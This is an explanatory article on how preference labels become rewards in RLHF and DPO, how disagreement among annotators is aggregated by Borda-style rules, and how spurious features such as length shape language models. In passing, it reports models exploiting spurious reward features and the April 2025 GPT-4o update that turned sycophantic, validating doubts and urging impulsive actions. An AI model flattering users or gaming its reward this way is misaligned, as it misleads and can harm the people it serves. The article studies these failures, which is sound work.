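# What preference labels encode beyond a single reward score, and how spurious features shape language models

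## How a human comparison becomes a reward and then a model's behaviour

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The developer first trains the model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, and usually also to imitate good answers that people have written. In preference training, the developer shows people two or more answers to the same prompt, records which one they choose, and adjusts the model to produce more answers like it. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Preference training suits qualities that nobody can write down as a rule, such as clarity or tact, because people can often tell which of two answers is better even when they couldn't have written either.

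A *preference label* records the prompt, the answers and which answer the annotator chose, but usually not why. The label is the same whether she chose an answer because it was correct, because it was longer or because it agreed with her. Training therefore has to estimate from many labels what people were choosing. Any property that tends to be more common in chosen answers than in rejected ones can end up in the model's behaviour, even if it doesn't make an answer better.

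### Who chooses, and under what instructions

Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of France. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert gives a pair of answers like "Paris." and "Paris – the capital since 987, home of the Eiffel Tower." The annotator in his example picks the longer answer.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is an early public account of the people who make such choices. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI to label data for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. It screened candidates partly on how often their rankings matched the researchers' own. The contractors ranked between four and nine answers for each of some 33,000 training prompts, and a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. The labelling screen encouraged them to mark ties when answers seemed equally good, but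 the team dropped ties before training, so the data contained no label meaning "about the same". Contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons (±1.5 points).

The contractors' instructions depended on what the labels were for. For the training data, contractors put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, the team put truthfulness and harmlessness first. The team also warned evaluators against "overly long or rambling answers", and an annotator following that advice might well have picked the bare "Paris." The contractors had not written most of the prompts, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a labeller could misread what the user wanted.

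Outsiders know less about later models because, according to Lambert, developers normally don't publish their instructions to labellers. He also shows that rating scales vary. Anthropic's early data used an eight-point scale that made labellers prefer one response, while other interfaces use a five-point scale with a tie in the middle. Nearly every developer then reduces the rating to "chosen" and "rejected", so slight and strong preferences enter training as the same label.

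### Fitting a score to the choices

A *reward model* takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Ouyang and colleagues built theirs from a language model with 6 billion parameters by replacing the layer that outputs words with one that outputs a score. That one score has to represent many different judgements.

To connect scores with choices, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ for two responses, and $r(x,y)$ for the score. The probability that an annotator chooses $y_1$ is then

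$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}},$$

where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a 50% chance. A lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%.

The developer does not know the scores and has to estimate them. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise

$$L(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

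where $y_w$ is the chosen response, $y_l$ the rejected one, and the average runs over all labelled pairs. If the model already scores the chosen response 1 point higher, the pair costs 0.31. If it has the order the wrong way round by 1 point, the pair costs 1.31 and pulls harder on the parameters. Now imagine that 100 people judge the Paris pair and 73 choose the longer answer. Taken alone, that pair has its lowest loss at a lead of $\log(73/27)$, or about 1. Disagreement between people thus turns into a smaller gap between scores. If all 100 chose the longer answer, no finite gap would be large enough, since widening it would always lower the loss a little more. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, deal with this in their mathematical treatment by adding a penalty on large scores, which guarantees a single best solution.

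In practice, few people judge the same pair, and the reward model must score responses that no annotator has seen. It can do this because it uses the same parameters to score every prompt. If a feature such as extra facts, or merely extra words, separates preferred from rejected responses across thousands of pairs, the reward model lowers its loss by scoring that feature higher. It then applies the same pattern to new responses.

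However many labels a developer collects, comparisons determine only the differences between scores for responses to the same prompt. Adding 10 points to every response to the Paris prompt leaves those differences, and so the predicted choices, unchanged. The amount added may differ from prompt to prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) states that two reward functions $r$ and $r'$ predict identical preferences whenever $r(x,y) - r'(x,y) = f(x)$, for any function $f$ of the prompt alone. A score of 5 on one prompt and 3 on another therefore does not establish that the first response is better. Comparisons alone also cannot show whether both answers to a prompt were good or both were bad. Ouyang and colleagues fixed the zero point by convention, shifting the scores so that answers written by their labellers averaged 0.

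### From the score to a changed model

The model that the developer now wants to improve is the *policy*, written $\pi(y \mid x)$: the probability that the model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. Its state before this stage is the *base policy*, $\pi_{\text{base}}$. Training seeks the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}\big),$$

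averaged over prompts. The KL divergence measures how far the new distribution over responses has moved from the old one, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it prevents the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

This problem has an exact solution:

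$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $Z(x)$ is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A few lines of algebra show why. Substituting $\pi^*$ into the objective turns it into $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The policy has no influence on the first term, and a KL divergence is never below zero and reaches zero only when the two distributions coincide. The best choice is therefore $\pi = \pi^*$. A constant added to all scores for a prompt multiplies $Z(x)$ by the same factor as every term in it and drops out, so what comparisons leave undetermined does no harm here.

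Suppose the base policy gives only the two Paris answers, the short one 60% of the time and the long one 40%, and the long one scores 1 point higher. With $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy gives the long answer 64% of the time. With $\beta = 0.5$ the share is 83%, and with $\beta = 0.1$ it exceeds 99.99%. At that lowest value, a 73-to-27 preference among annotators for the long answer has become near-certainty in the policy's output, and optimisation can amplify other features of the labels in the same way. Because the formula multiplies the base policy's probabilities, a response that had zero probability before training still has zero probability afterwards.

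$Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, so nobody can compute it directly for a real model. Developers use reinforcement learning to approach the optimum. The policy generates a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm changes the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) for this, with $\beta = 0.02$ and 256,000 scored responses. The effect of this $\beta$ depends on the scale of the rewards, because doubling every score changes the optimum in the same way as halving $\beta$.

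Best-of-N leaves the model's parameters unchanged. The developer samples N responses from the base policy, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one. In the Paris example, the long answer is selected whenever it appears at least once among the samples, which happens with probability $1 - 0.6^N$, or 87% for N = 4. Only the order of the scores matters, so a lead of 0.01 works as well as a lead of 10. Every reply requires generating N responses, though a developer can also train a model on the selected ones.

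Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, drops the separate reward model. They took the formula for the optimum and solved it for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between scores for the same prompt, so the troublesome $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss that contains nothing but the policy, the base policy and the labels:

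$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

Minimising the DPO loss raises the probability of chosen responses relative to rejected ones, with the largest effect on pairs that the policy currently orders wrongly. In tests on sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as effective as PPO. But DPO fits the same labels under the same Bradley-Terry assumption. The reward is now implicit in the policy, so if annotators tended to choose longer answers, the loss will push the policy towards longer answers without a separate reward model. DPO learns from a fixed collection of responses, whereas in PPO the reward model keeps scoring new responses that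 the policy writes as it changes.

### Human comparisons among other rewards, 2025–2026

Human choices are now one of several sources of reward. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes reward models fitted to human preferences, AI judges that replace human annotators, and programs that check answers automatically, such as unit tests for code. It also lists grading against a written rubric. Code can even produce preference labels. Lambert gives the example of a prompt that demands an answer in all lowercase. The developer samples one response with that instruction and one without it, and a program checks which one complies. Lambert reports that in such narrow domains, pairs built automatically can work better than pairs that a person judged for quality.

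Recent documents from OpenAI and Anthropic show that both companies still use human judgement in developing their models. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes reinforcement learning with many reward signals, for correctness, helpfulness, safety, fit with the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like the answers. An update in April 2025 added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each click rates a single response, so it is not strictly a comparison. Users chose between responses side by side at a later stage, when OpenAI tested a finished candidate before release. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, Anthropic writes that it pays workers for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. It says the later training stages aim to make the model behave in line with the values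 in a written constitution. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for the same model lists "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning", which could cover choices by both people and AI judges.

None of this shows how much weight human comparisons carry relative to the other signals. Lambert says there has been little auditing of how a laboratory's specification shapes its data and, through the data, the model's behaviour. His division of labour is still a sensible guide, with automatic checks for tasks that have a correct answer and preferences for those that don't. Tone, length and manner mostly fall under preferences.

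### What makes a feature spurious

A *spurious feature* is a property of a response that predicts labels or raises the learned reward but does not make the response better for its purpose. Wang and colleagues similarly describe a policy as exploiting such features when it produces more of a surface trait that correlates with high scores but has no causal connection to success at the task. A feature is spurious in a given setting if changing it, with everything else in the response held fixed, would raise the reward without making the response serve its purpose better. The definition refers to purpose because the same property can help one reader and hinder another.

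Some spurious features, such as padding, are ones that people do not want at all. The longer Paris answer may have won because it contained a date and a landmark, but a reward model can also lower its loss by giving credit for the extra words. An answer that restates the question and then repeats itself will get some of that credit, even though Ouyang and colleagues instructed their evaluators to treat this as a fault. A developer can remove the credit for padding without taking away anything users value.

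Other features are welcome in one context and harmful in another. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that runs a college-admissions chatbot for high-school students and asks its customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most customers come from richer families and prefer other content, so training teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less. Leaving it out slightly improves the answer for the majority but badly harms the students who need the money. The student's income is *hidden context* because it affects the label but isn't an input to the reward model. A fixed bonus or penalty for mentioning the grant wouldn't serve everyone, so the reward would need to depend on who is asking.

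Optimisation can also push a feature beyond the amount people want. Most users like an agreeable assistant, but after the April 2025 update, OpenAI found that GPT-4o was validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. It began to withdraw the update three days after its stated release date. OpenAI initially assessed that several changes, each harmless alone, had together weakened the main reward signal that held such behaviour in check. It thought thumbs-up data had probably added to the shift, because user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. The company did not isolate the effect of thumbs-up data, so the episode is weak evidence about that signal. It does illustrate why a preference for more of a feature, learned from ordinary responses, is a poor guide to how much is enough. A pairwise label can record that the warmer of two answers won, but not how much warmth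 would be too much.

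## What is lost when many judgements are fitted by one number

The chatbot stopped mentioning the Pell Grant because the students judged by different standards and the reward model had to give each response a single score. The labels it learned from were not mistaken, and the result would have been the same even if every student had answered honestly.

### Hidden context and its sources

Siththaranjan and colleagues describe this situation with a second variable. Fix a prompt and let $u(y,z)$ be the value of response $y$ in hidden context $z$, which changes from label to label. Each annotator picks the response with the higher value in her context, or either one with equal probability if the values are equal. Apart from ties, the labels then reveal only an average over contexts:

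$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\mathbf{1}\{u(y_1,z) > u(y_2,z)\}\big].$$

They list four sources of hidden context, $z$. An annotator may know something about her circumstances that isn't in the reward model's input, such as the day of the week. The developer may have merged labels that people gave for different objectives. Annotators may want different things, in which case $z$ is the annotator's identity. One person's judgement may also waver, in which case $z$ is her error at that moment.

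The Bradley-Terry model uses the same formula for error and principled disagreement, and the labels don't separate them either. If 73 of 100 people choose the longer answer about Paris, 73 may firmly prefer longer answers and 27 firmly prefer shorter ones, or all 100 may lean the same way, each with a 73% chance of choosing the longer answer. The model fits the same reward gap of about 1 in both cases.

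Context is hidden only if the reward model can't infer it from its input. Siththaranjan and colleagues encountered this with HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset. In one part, people chose the more helpful response, and in the other, the less harmful one. A reward model trained on both parts handled the conflict fairly well because most prompts in the harmlessness part were designed to elicit harm, so the model could infer the criterion from the prompt. To hide the criterion, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite one.

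They then tested reward models on 187 pairs of responses, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreaks, which are prompts built to trick a chatbot into harmful answers. The reward model trained only on helpfulness labels scored the harmful response higher in 52.4% of pairs, compared with 3.7% for the model trained only on harmlessness labels and 25.1% for the model trained on a mixture of the two. On ordinary requests, the harmlessness model identified the more helpful response 49.5% of the time, no better than guessing, and the mixed model did so 68.2% of the time. The mixed model therefore kept most of the helpfulness but lost much of the protection. Some of that loss may come from poor labels, since GPT-3.5 agreed with the human annotators only 63% of the time when applying the same criterion.

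### Four ratings and one verdict in UltraFeedback

Developers often use DPO with UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 rated answers from 17 language models for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following. The version they most often train on drops the four ratings and keeps one "chosen" and one "rejected" answer per prompt.

*MAPES* (2026), a method that trains separate models for separate values, sorted 43,080 pairs for training by the quality on which the chosen answer had its largest lead. Helpfulness accounted for 14,169 pairs, honesty for 11,393, instruction-following for 6,352 and truthfulness for 5,749. Ties went to helpfulness first, so its count is probably somewhat inflated. In the remaining 5,417 pairs, about one in eight, the chosen answer did not lead on any of the four qualities, so an average of the four ratings could not have produced those verdicts.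 "Chosen" therefore means different things in different pairs, and the reward model gets no information about which meaning applies.

In 2026, *Helpful or Safe?* tested what the single verdict favours by re-scoring 500 random UltraFeedback pairs with three existing reward models. Two general-purpose models put the chosen answer first in 73.0% and 74.6% of pairs. One of them had not trained on UltraFeedback, so it couldn't have memorised the labels. The third score, from a component trained on separate safety data, put the chosen answer first in only 45.2% of pairs, which is below chance by slightly more than sampling error would explain (p = 0.033).

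The paper interprets this as a sign that the labels encode a particular trade-off between helpfulness and safety, not quality in general. The figures are also consistent with the labels being nearly unrelated to safety, since safety was not among the four qualities that GPT-4 rated and 45.2% is close to 50%. Safety scores also do little to distinguish two answers when neither could hurt anyone. In either case, a developer who trains on these labels can't count on them to favour the safer answer. Not every disagreement reflects a difference in values, either. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) notes that GPT-4 often gave both answers the same score, and that human agreement with UltraFeedback was only 59–68%.

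### The rule inside the fit

When annotators disagree, the Bradley-Terry loss settles the matter by a rule that nobody chose on purpose. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that it ranks responses by their *Borda count*, after a voting method that Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the 18th century. For a set $Y$ of possible responses to one prompt,

$$B(y) = \frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{y' \in Y} P(y \succ y'),$$

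where a response's comparison with itself counts as one half. The Borda count is the average share of annotators who would prefer $y$ to a response drawn at random from the set. If $\hat r$ is the fitted score, then

$$\hat r(y_1) > \hat r(y_2) \iff B(y_1) > B(y_2).$$

The proof assumes unlimited labels on pairs that the developer draws uniformly at random. It also assumes that each response's score can be fitted independently of the others, and that the loss includes the small penalty on large scores.

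The reason lies in what happens at the minimum of the loss. Leaving the small penalty aside, setting the derivative with respect to one response's score to zero gives

$$\sum_{y' \neq y} \sigma\big(\hat r(y) - \hat r(y')\big) = \sum_{y' \neq y} P(y \succ y').$$

The left side is the number of wins that the fitted scores predict for $y$ when it meets every rival once, and the right side is the number that annotators would actually give it. The fit must match each response's total but can get individual pairings wrong. Since a higher score always means a higher predicted total, the scores must rank responses in the same order as their actual totals. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace this identity to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on scoring tournaments. They also give the version for unequal sampling, in which each rival counts in proportion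 to how often it appears in comparisons.

With only two responses, the Borda count reduces to a majority vote. Put numbers on the Pell Grant case. Suppose 80% of students lose 1 unit of value from reading about the grant, because it wastes their time, and 20% gain 10. Including the information is worth

$$0.2 \times 10 - 0.8 \times 1 = 1.2$$

units to the average student. But 80% of the labels favour leaving it out, so the fitted reward puts omission ahead by $\ln(0.8/0.2) = \ln 4$, or about 1.39. If the base policy includes the information half the time, the optimal policy with $\beta = 1$ leaves it out in 80% of replies. With $\beta = 0.1$ it includes the grant about once in a million.

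Noise in the students' choices weakens this result but does not reverse it. If each student chose according to her own Bradley-Terry model, those who lose 1 unit would pick omission only 73% of the time, while those who gain 10 would almost always pick inclusion. Omission would then win 58% of comparisons, and its fitted reward would be 0.34 higher. With this smaller lead, 97% of replies would still leave out the grant at $\beta = 0.1$.

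Siththaranjan and colleagues also explain the minority's small influence by showing that a response's Borda count equals the average, over contexts, of its percentile among all the responses in that context. Each student's contribution therefore stays between 0 and 1, however much she stands to gain or lose. Averaging utilities would give full weight to what the low-income students stand to gain or lose. The researchers add that this isn't always desirable, because a system that follows the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

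### A losing response can decide the winner

Now suppose there are three responses, and 60% of annotators rank A over B over C, while the other 40% rank B over C over A. The table below shows the share of annotators who prefer each row's response to each column's.

| | over A | over B | over C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 60% | 60% | 0.57 |
| B | 40% | 50% | 100% | 0.63 |
| C | 40% | 0% | 50% | 0.30 |

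Most annotators prefer A to B, and most prefer A to C. But B has the highest Borda count, because everyone prefers it to C. Solving the equations above without the penalty gives B a reward about 0.31 higher than A's. The fitted reward model predicts that 42% of annotators will choose A over B, but 60% do.

Without C in the pool, A beats B by $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or 0.41. No annotator ranks C first, yet its presence reverses the order of the other two. With unequal sampling, B scores highest once C makes up more than 20% of the pool. That share depends on which answers the developer's model generates, not on what anyone wants. C's share rises if the model words the same weak answer in many slightly different ways. Halpern and colleagues discuss a proposed correction that gives less weight to responses in crowded regions, but it requires defining how similar two responses must be to count as near-copies.

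A compromise that no one ranks last, like B, sometimes deserves to win. But Siththaranjan and colleagues construct a case with the same pattern in which the compromise is clearly worse on average. Response A has a value of 10 for 60% of people and 0 for the rest, B has a value of 3 for 90% and 1 for the rest, and C has a value of 2 for everyone. The averages are 6 for A, 2.8 for B and 2 for C, and in every pairing the majority prefers the response with the higher average. The Borda count still ranks B first, with 0.60 to A's 0.57. According to Halpern and colleagues, critics of Borda's rule have long complained that it can favour bland options over distinctive ones that people either love or hate.

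Preparing the data differently changes the winner again. Some developers collect several votes on each pair and keep only the majority's choice. As Halpern and colleagues explain, the fit then ranks responses by how many head-to-head contests they win, a method known as the Copeland rule. In the table, A wins two contests and B wins one, so A comes first. Discarding the minority's votes therefore replaces one voting rule with another, even though it looks like removing noise.

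Voters can also gain under Borda's rule by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% who prefer A pretend to rank C above B, B's count falls to 0.43 and A wins with 0.57. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators who want to influence a model have a reason to do the same.

### Cycles and missing intensity

Some patterns of disagreement don't fit any ranking. Suppose a third of annotators rank A over B over C, another third rank B over C over A, and the last third rank C over A over B. Each person is consistent, but two thirds of the annotators prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Social choice theorists call this a Condorcet cycle. A single annotator can also produce one if she judges responses by accuracy, brevity and warmth and picks whichever is better on two of the three.

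Numerical scores can't represent a cycle of preferences. All three responses here have a Borda count of 0.5 and receive equal scores, so the reward model predicts an even split on every pair, and optimisation leaves the base policy's probabilities unchanged. If the groups differ slightly in size, the scores will differ too, and strong optimisation will pick one winner even though a clear majority prefers another response to it. How often real annotators form cycles is an empirical question.

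A more general problem is that the labels don't record how strongly people feel. Suppose half of all users gain 3 units of utility from an extra paragraph and half lose 1. Now suppose instead that half gain 1 and half lose 3. The labels split evenly in both cases, but users gain 1 unit on average in the first and lose 1 in the second. Siththaranjan and colleagues use this pair of cases to prove that no deterministic method can always recover the order of average utilities from such comparisons, however many labels the developer collects. Replacing the Bradley-Terry loss with a better one wouldn't help, because the data are identical in both cases.

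Collecting different data might recover some of what a single number loses. Halpern and colleagues review results showing that, given some assumptions about a population's structure, two comparisons from each annotator are enough to identify the kinds of annotator it contains. The time someone takes to choose can also indicate how strongly she feels. A developer who removes the annotator's identity from each label, or records only the final click, loses such information.

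### When responses share parameters

In all these examples, each response's score could be adjusted independently. A real reward model can't do this because its scores depend on shared parameters. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied how this constraint affects two requirements that voting theorists consider basic. *Pareto optimality* requires that if every annotator prefers one response to another, the preferred response ranks higher. *Pairwise majority consistency* requires that if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the reward model can express that ranking, the fitting method returns it.

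The Borda count fails the majority requirement. In the table above, the ranking A over B over C agrees with the majority on every pair, but Borda puts B first. Borda still satisfies unanimity, because a response that everyone prefers to another always has the higher count. Ge and colleagues prove that this guarantee can fail when the reward must be a weighted sum of features.

Their construction is easier to follow if we call its two abstract features detail and warmth. Measured from some baseline, response A has 2 units of detail and 1 of warmth, B has 1 of each, and C has none of either. In this example, 60% of annotators rank A over B over C, and 40% rank them in the reverse order. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives detail a weight of about 0.27 and warmth a weight of 0. We then add a near-copy of each response with slightly less detail than the original. The copy of C also has a little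 more warmth.

Every annotator prefers the copy of C, which is slightly warmer and less detailed, to C itself. The majority cares enough about warmth to give up some detail, and the minority dislikes detail. But the large gaps between A, B and C determine the weights, and the copies are so close to the originals that they hardly change them. The fitted reward still credits detail and almost ignores warmth, so it scores the copy below C, contrary to the one preference that all annotators share.

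The proof covers a broad class of loss functions, including the logistic loss of the Bradley-Terry model, and it holds even when annotators rank all the responses. More labels of the usual kind therefore won't fix the problem. Ge and colleagues offer a rule that meets both requirements. It builds a ranking from the top down, choosing for each position the response with the most head-to-head majority wins among those the features allow there, and it never contradicts a unanimous preference. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) describes a practical algorithm that violates the two requirements less often than a linear Bradley-Terry fit does.

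These results show that such failures can occur, not that they are common. Ge and colleagues say that their results are theoretical and that they did not aim to outperform existing training. Their model also holds the features fixed, whereas developers often train the features along with the weights. Halpern and colleagues cite later work that extends the failure of unanimity to richer families of rewards. Perfect unanimity is rare, but the result matters because a method that can overrule everyone can presumably overrule a large majority too.

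### How much the average user can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study how much average utility users can lose through the aggregation. In their model, each user has her own utility $u(y)$ between 0 and 1 for each response $y$, and she chooses according to a Bradley-Terry model, preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\sigma\big(\eta\,(u(y_1) - u(y_2))\big)$. A larger $\eta$ means that choices follow utilities more closely. The *distortion* of a training method is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces, computed for the population of users that makes this ratio largest.

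The ratio can be calculated for the Pell Grant case, with utilities rescaled to fit between 0 and 1. Suppose the 80% get a utility of 0.1 if the information is omitted and 0 if it is included, while the 20% get 0 if it is omitted and 1 if it is included. Average utility is then 0.2 with the information and 0.08 without it, so a policy that always omits it has a ratio of 0.2/0.08 = 2.5 on this population.

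Gölz and colleagues prove that some loss of this kind is unavoidable. If each user supplies one comparison, then for any training method there is a population on which the ratio is at least

$$\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}.$$

At $\eta = 10$, which reproduces the noisy version of the Pell Grant case, this limit is 5. Some training methods get closer to it than others. When $\eta$ is large and there is no penalty for moving away from the base policy, the worst case for RLHF is at least about $\eta$, twice the unavoidable minimum, and grows no faster than $\eta^2$.

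Limiting the policy's distance from the base policy makes the guarantee for RLHF much weaker, and its distortion can then grow exponentially in $\eta$. If the developer draws the two responses in a pair in a correlated way, the distortion has no bound that depends on $\eta$ alone. This is partly because, under the limit, the sizes of the score gaps affect how much probability moves to each response, and the Borda theorem guarantees only the order of the scores. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis because the two methods produce the same policy.

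An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback stays close to the unavoidable minimum with or without the limit. Instead of scoring responses, it looks for the policy whose responses do best in comparisons against those of its strongest rival policy. In the cycle of A, B and C, it would give each response a third of the probability if there were no penalty.

These bounds describe the worst case over all possible populations. A method with a poor worst case may still do well on the disagreements annotators actually have, and the bounds don't measure the loss in any deployed model. Gölz and colleagues also analyse one prompt at a time and don't address generalisation between prompts.

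### When one score is enough

Single scores work well when annotators share a criterion and differ only by error. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a version of this for the case where each response has an average utility and hidden context only adds noise to it. If the noise is independent between responses and has the same distribution for all of them, then under a mild further condition the fitted scores rank the responses in the same order as their average utilities. Fatigue, slips and honest uncertainty can all produce noise like this. The assumption seems reasonable when annotators judge, for example, whether one of two summaries leaves out a key date.

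Assuming the same distribution for every response is restrictive, though. In a simulation, Siththaranjan and colleagues gave each option a number $a$ between 0 and 1. Options below 0.8 were worth $a$. Each option above 0.8 was worth either $2a$ or nothing, with equal chances, so its average was still $a$. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count and departed from the averages. The Borda formula ranks the option with the highest average value, 1, level with an option worth 0.45. People might judge all factual answers with about the same error, but jokes, blunt advice and unusual prose probably divide them more than safe alternatives do.

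A related worry is what a choice expresses. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) showed people short stretches of behaviour in a simple simulated grid world. People's choices depended less on the reward collected in each stretch than on how good the decisions were. For example, a car that escapes a crash with a scrape can look better than one that is still unharmed but speeding towards a wall. This is a problem for reward models that score fragments of a longer task. The problem disappears for two complete answers to the same prompt, because reward and decision quality predict the same choices when both stretches start from the same point, run to the end and involve no chance.

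A chatbot that must answer has to favour some responses over others. Under the DPO formula, the reward $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{base}})$ makes $\pi$ optimal for any policy $\pi$ that gives some probability to every response the base policy can produce. Even a policy from Nash learning could therefore have come from a single score per response. Developers who drop the reward model still have to settle disagreements, and every way of doing so has drawbacks. Maximising average utility requires comparing one person's gain with another's loss, which pairwise labels don't support, while a majority rule ignores how much the minority cares.

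A single reward score can still reflect differences between students when the prompt reveals them. If a student mentions her family's income, an ordinary reward model with enough labels from students like her can learn to favour telling her about the Pell Grant. If the prompt doesn't mention income, distributional reward models, which return a spread of scores for each response, can at least show that students disagree.

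## What preference datasets contain, feature by feature

In the Pell Grant example, we know from the start which feature divides the students, but a developer with 100,000 comparisons usually doesn't know which features influenced the annotators' choices. She can train a reward model that predicts those choices fairly well, but its scores don't show why annotators preferred one response to another. Many earlier studies measured whether annotators favoured a property picked in advance, such as length or politeness, which only works for properties that somebody has thought to check.

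Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, tried to find the properties in the data instead. Using a method they first released in October 2025, they listed the ways paired responses differ in seven public datasets, described each difference in words and estimated how well it predicts the choice.

### Measurable and expressed preferences

A label can reveal a preference only for something that varies between the two responses. If the two responses in every pair reflect the same values, whether secular or traditional, the labels can't show which values annotators prefer. Movva and colleagues call the features that vary a dataset's *measurable preferences*, and the ones that also predict the labels its *expressed preferences*. Measurable preferences depend on how the developer generates the responses, so she can check them before paying for any labels.

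PRISM and Community Alignment both instructed annotators to start conversations about values, but they generated the responses differently. PRISM sampled responses from 21 language models, and its pairs differ mostly in style, tone and whether the model engages at all with a topic such as abortion. Community Alignment asked one model for four answers with "diverse values", and its pairs are more uniform in style but differ in content. For example, one response recommends luxury and another a tight budget. A developer who wanted to know how people feel about refusals would learn little from Community Alignment, because its responses don't vary in whether they refuse.

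### From pairs of responses to named features

Movva and colleagues first turn each response into an *embedding*, a list of 1,536 numbers that a separate model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They then subtract one response's list from the other's. The result reflects how the two responses differ, but a person can't interpret the individual numbers.

A *sparse autoencoder* makes the difference readable. It is a small neural network that learns to rebuild its input from a few building blocks. Writing $e(y)$ for the embedding of response $y$, it approximates

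$$e(y_1) - e(y_2) \approx \sum_{j=1}^{32} z_j\, d_j,$$

where each $d_j$ is a fixed pattern of 1,536 numbers and $z_j$ is the strength of that pattern in this pair. Training makes the approximation as close as possible while letting only about four of the 32 strengths differ from zero in an average pair. Because the network has so few patterns to work with, each one has to capture a difference that recurs across many pairs. The strength is positive if $y_1$ has more of the feature and negative if $y_2$ does. For the two Paris answers, a feature for background facts might be active, while features for refusals and emojis would be zero.

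The researchers trained a separate autoencoder on each dataset and chose 32 features as a compromise. On Community Alignment, going from 32 to 128 features increased the number of distinct features from 24 to 72, but longer lists did not predict labels any better.

At this point a feature is only a pattern of numbers. To name it, Movva and colleagues show GPT-5 five pairs of responses in which the feature is strong and ask what distinguishes the responses. GPT-5-mini then judges which response in each of 300 other pairs better fits that description. If those judgements don't correlate significantly with the feature's strength, they drop the feature. On average about 20 of the 32 features passed, compared with only about five when they replaced the autoencoder with principal components, a standard way of summarising data. Even with the autoencoder, the correlation averaged only 0.33, so a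 name such as "refuses user's request" is approximate, and they advise developers to read the examples behind it.

The last step brings in the labels. For each feature, they fit

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\big(b + w_j z_j + c\,\ell\big),$$

where $\ell$ is the difference in word count, $b$ and $c$ are constants to be fitted, and $w_j$ is the weight of the feature. Including $\ell$ keeps a feature from getting credit merely because longer answers tend to have it.

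Each reported effect is the difference in win rate, at equal length, between pairs in which a response has more of the feature and pairs in which its rival does. An effect of +19 percentage points therefore means that a response wins about 59.5% of the time, not 69%, when it has more of the feature, and about 40.5% of the time when its rival does.

### How much of the choice the features explain

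Movva and colleagues tested the features together using AUC, the probability that a predictor gives a higher score to a randomly drawn pair in which the first response won than to one in which it lost. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. Over five datasets, the features reached a mean AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model they fine-tuned from a language model with 3 billion parameters. On average, the features captured 67% of the reward model's advantage over guessing.

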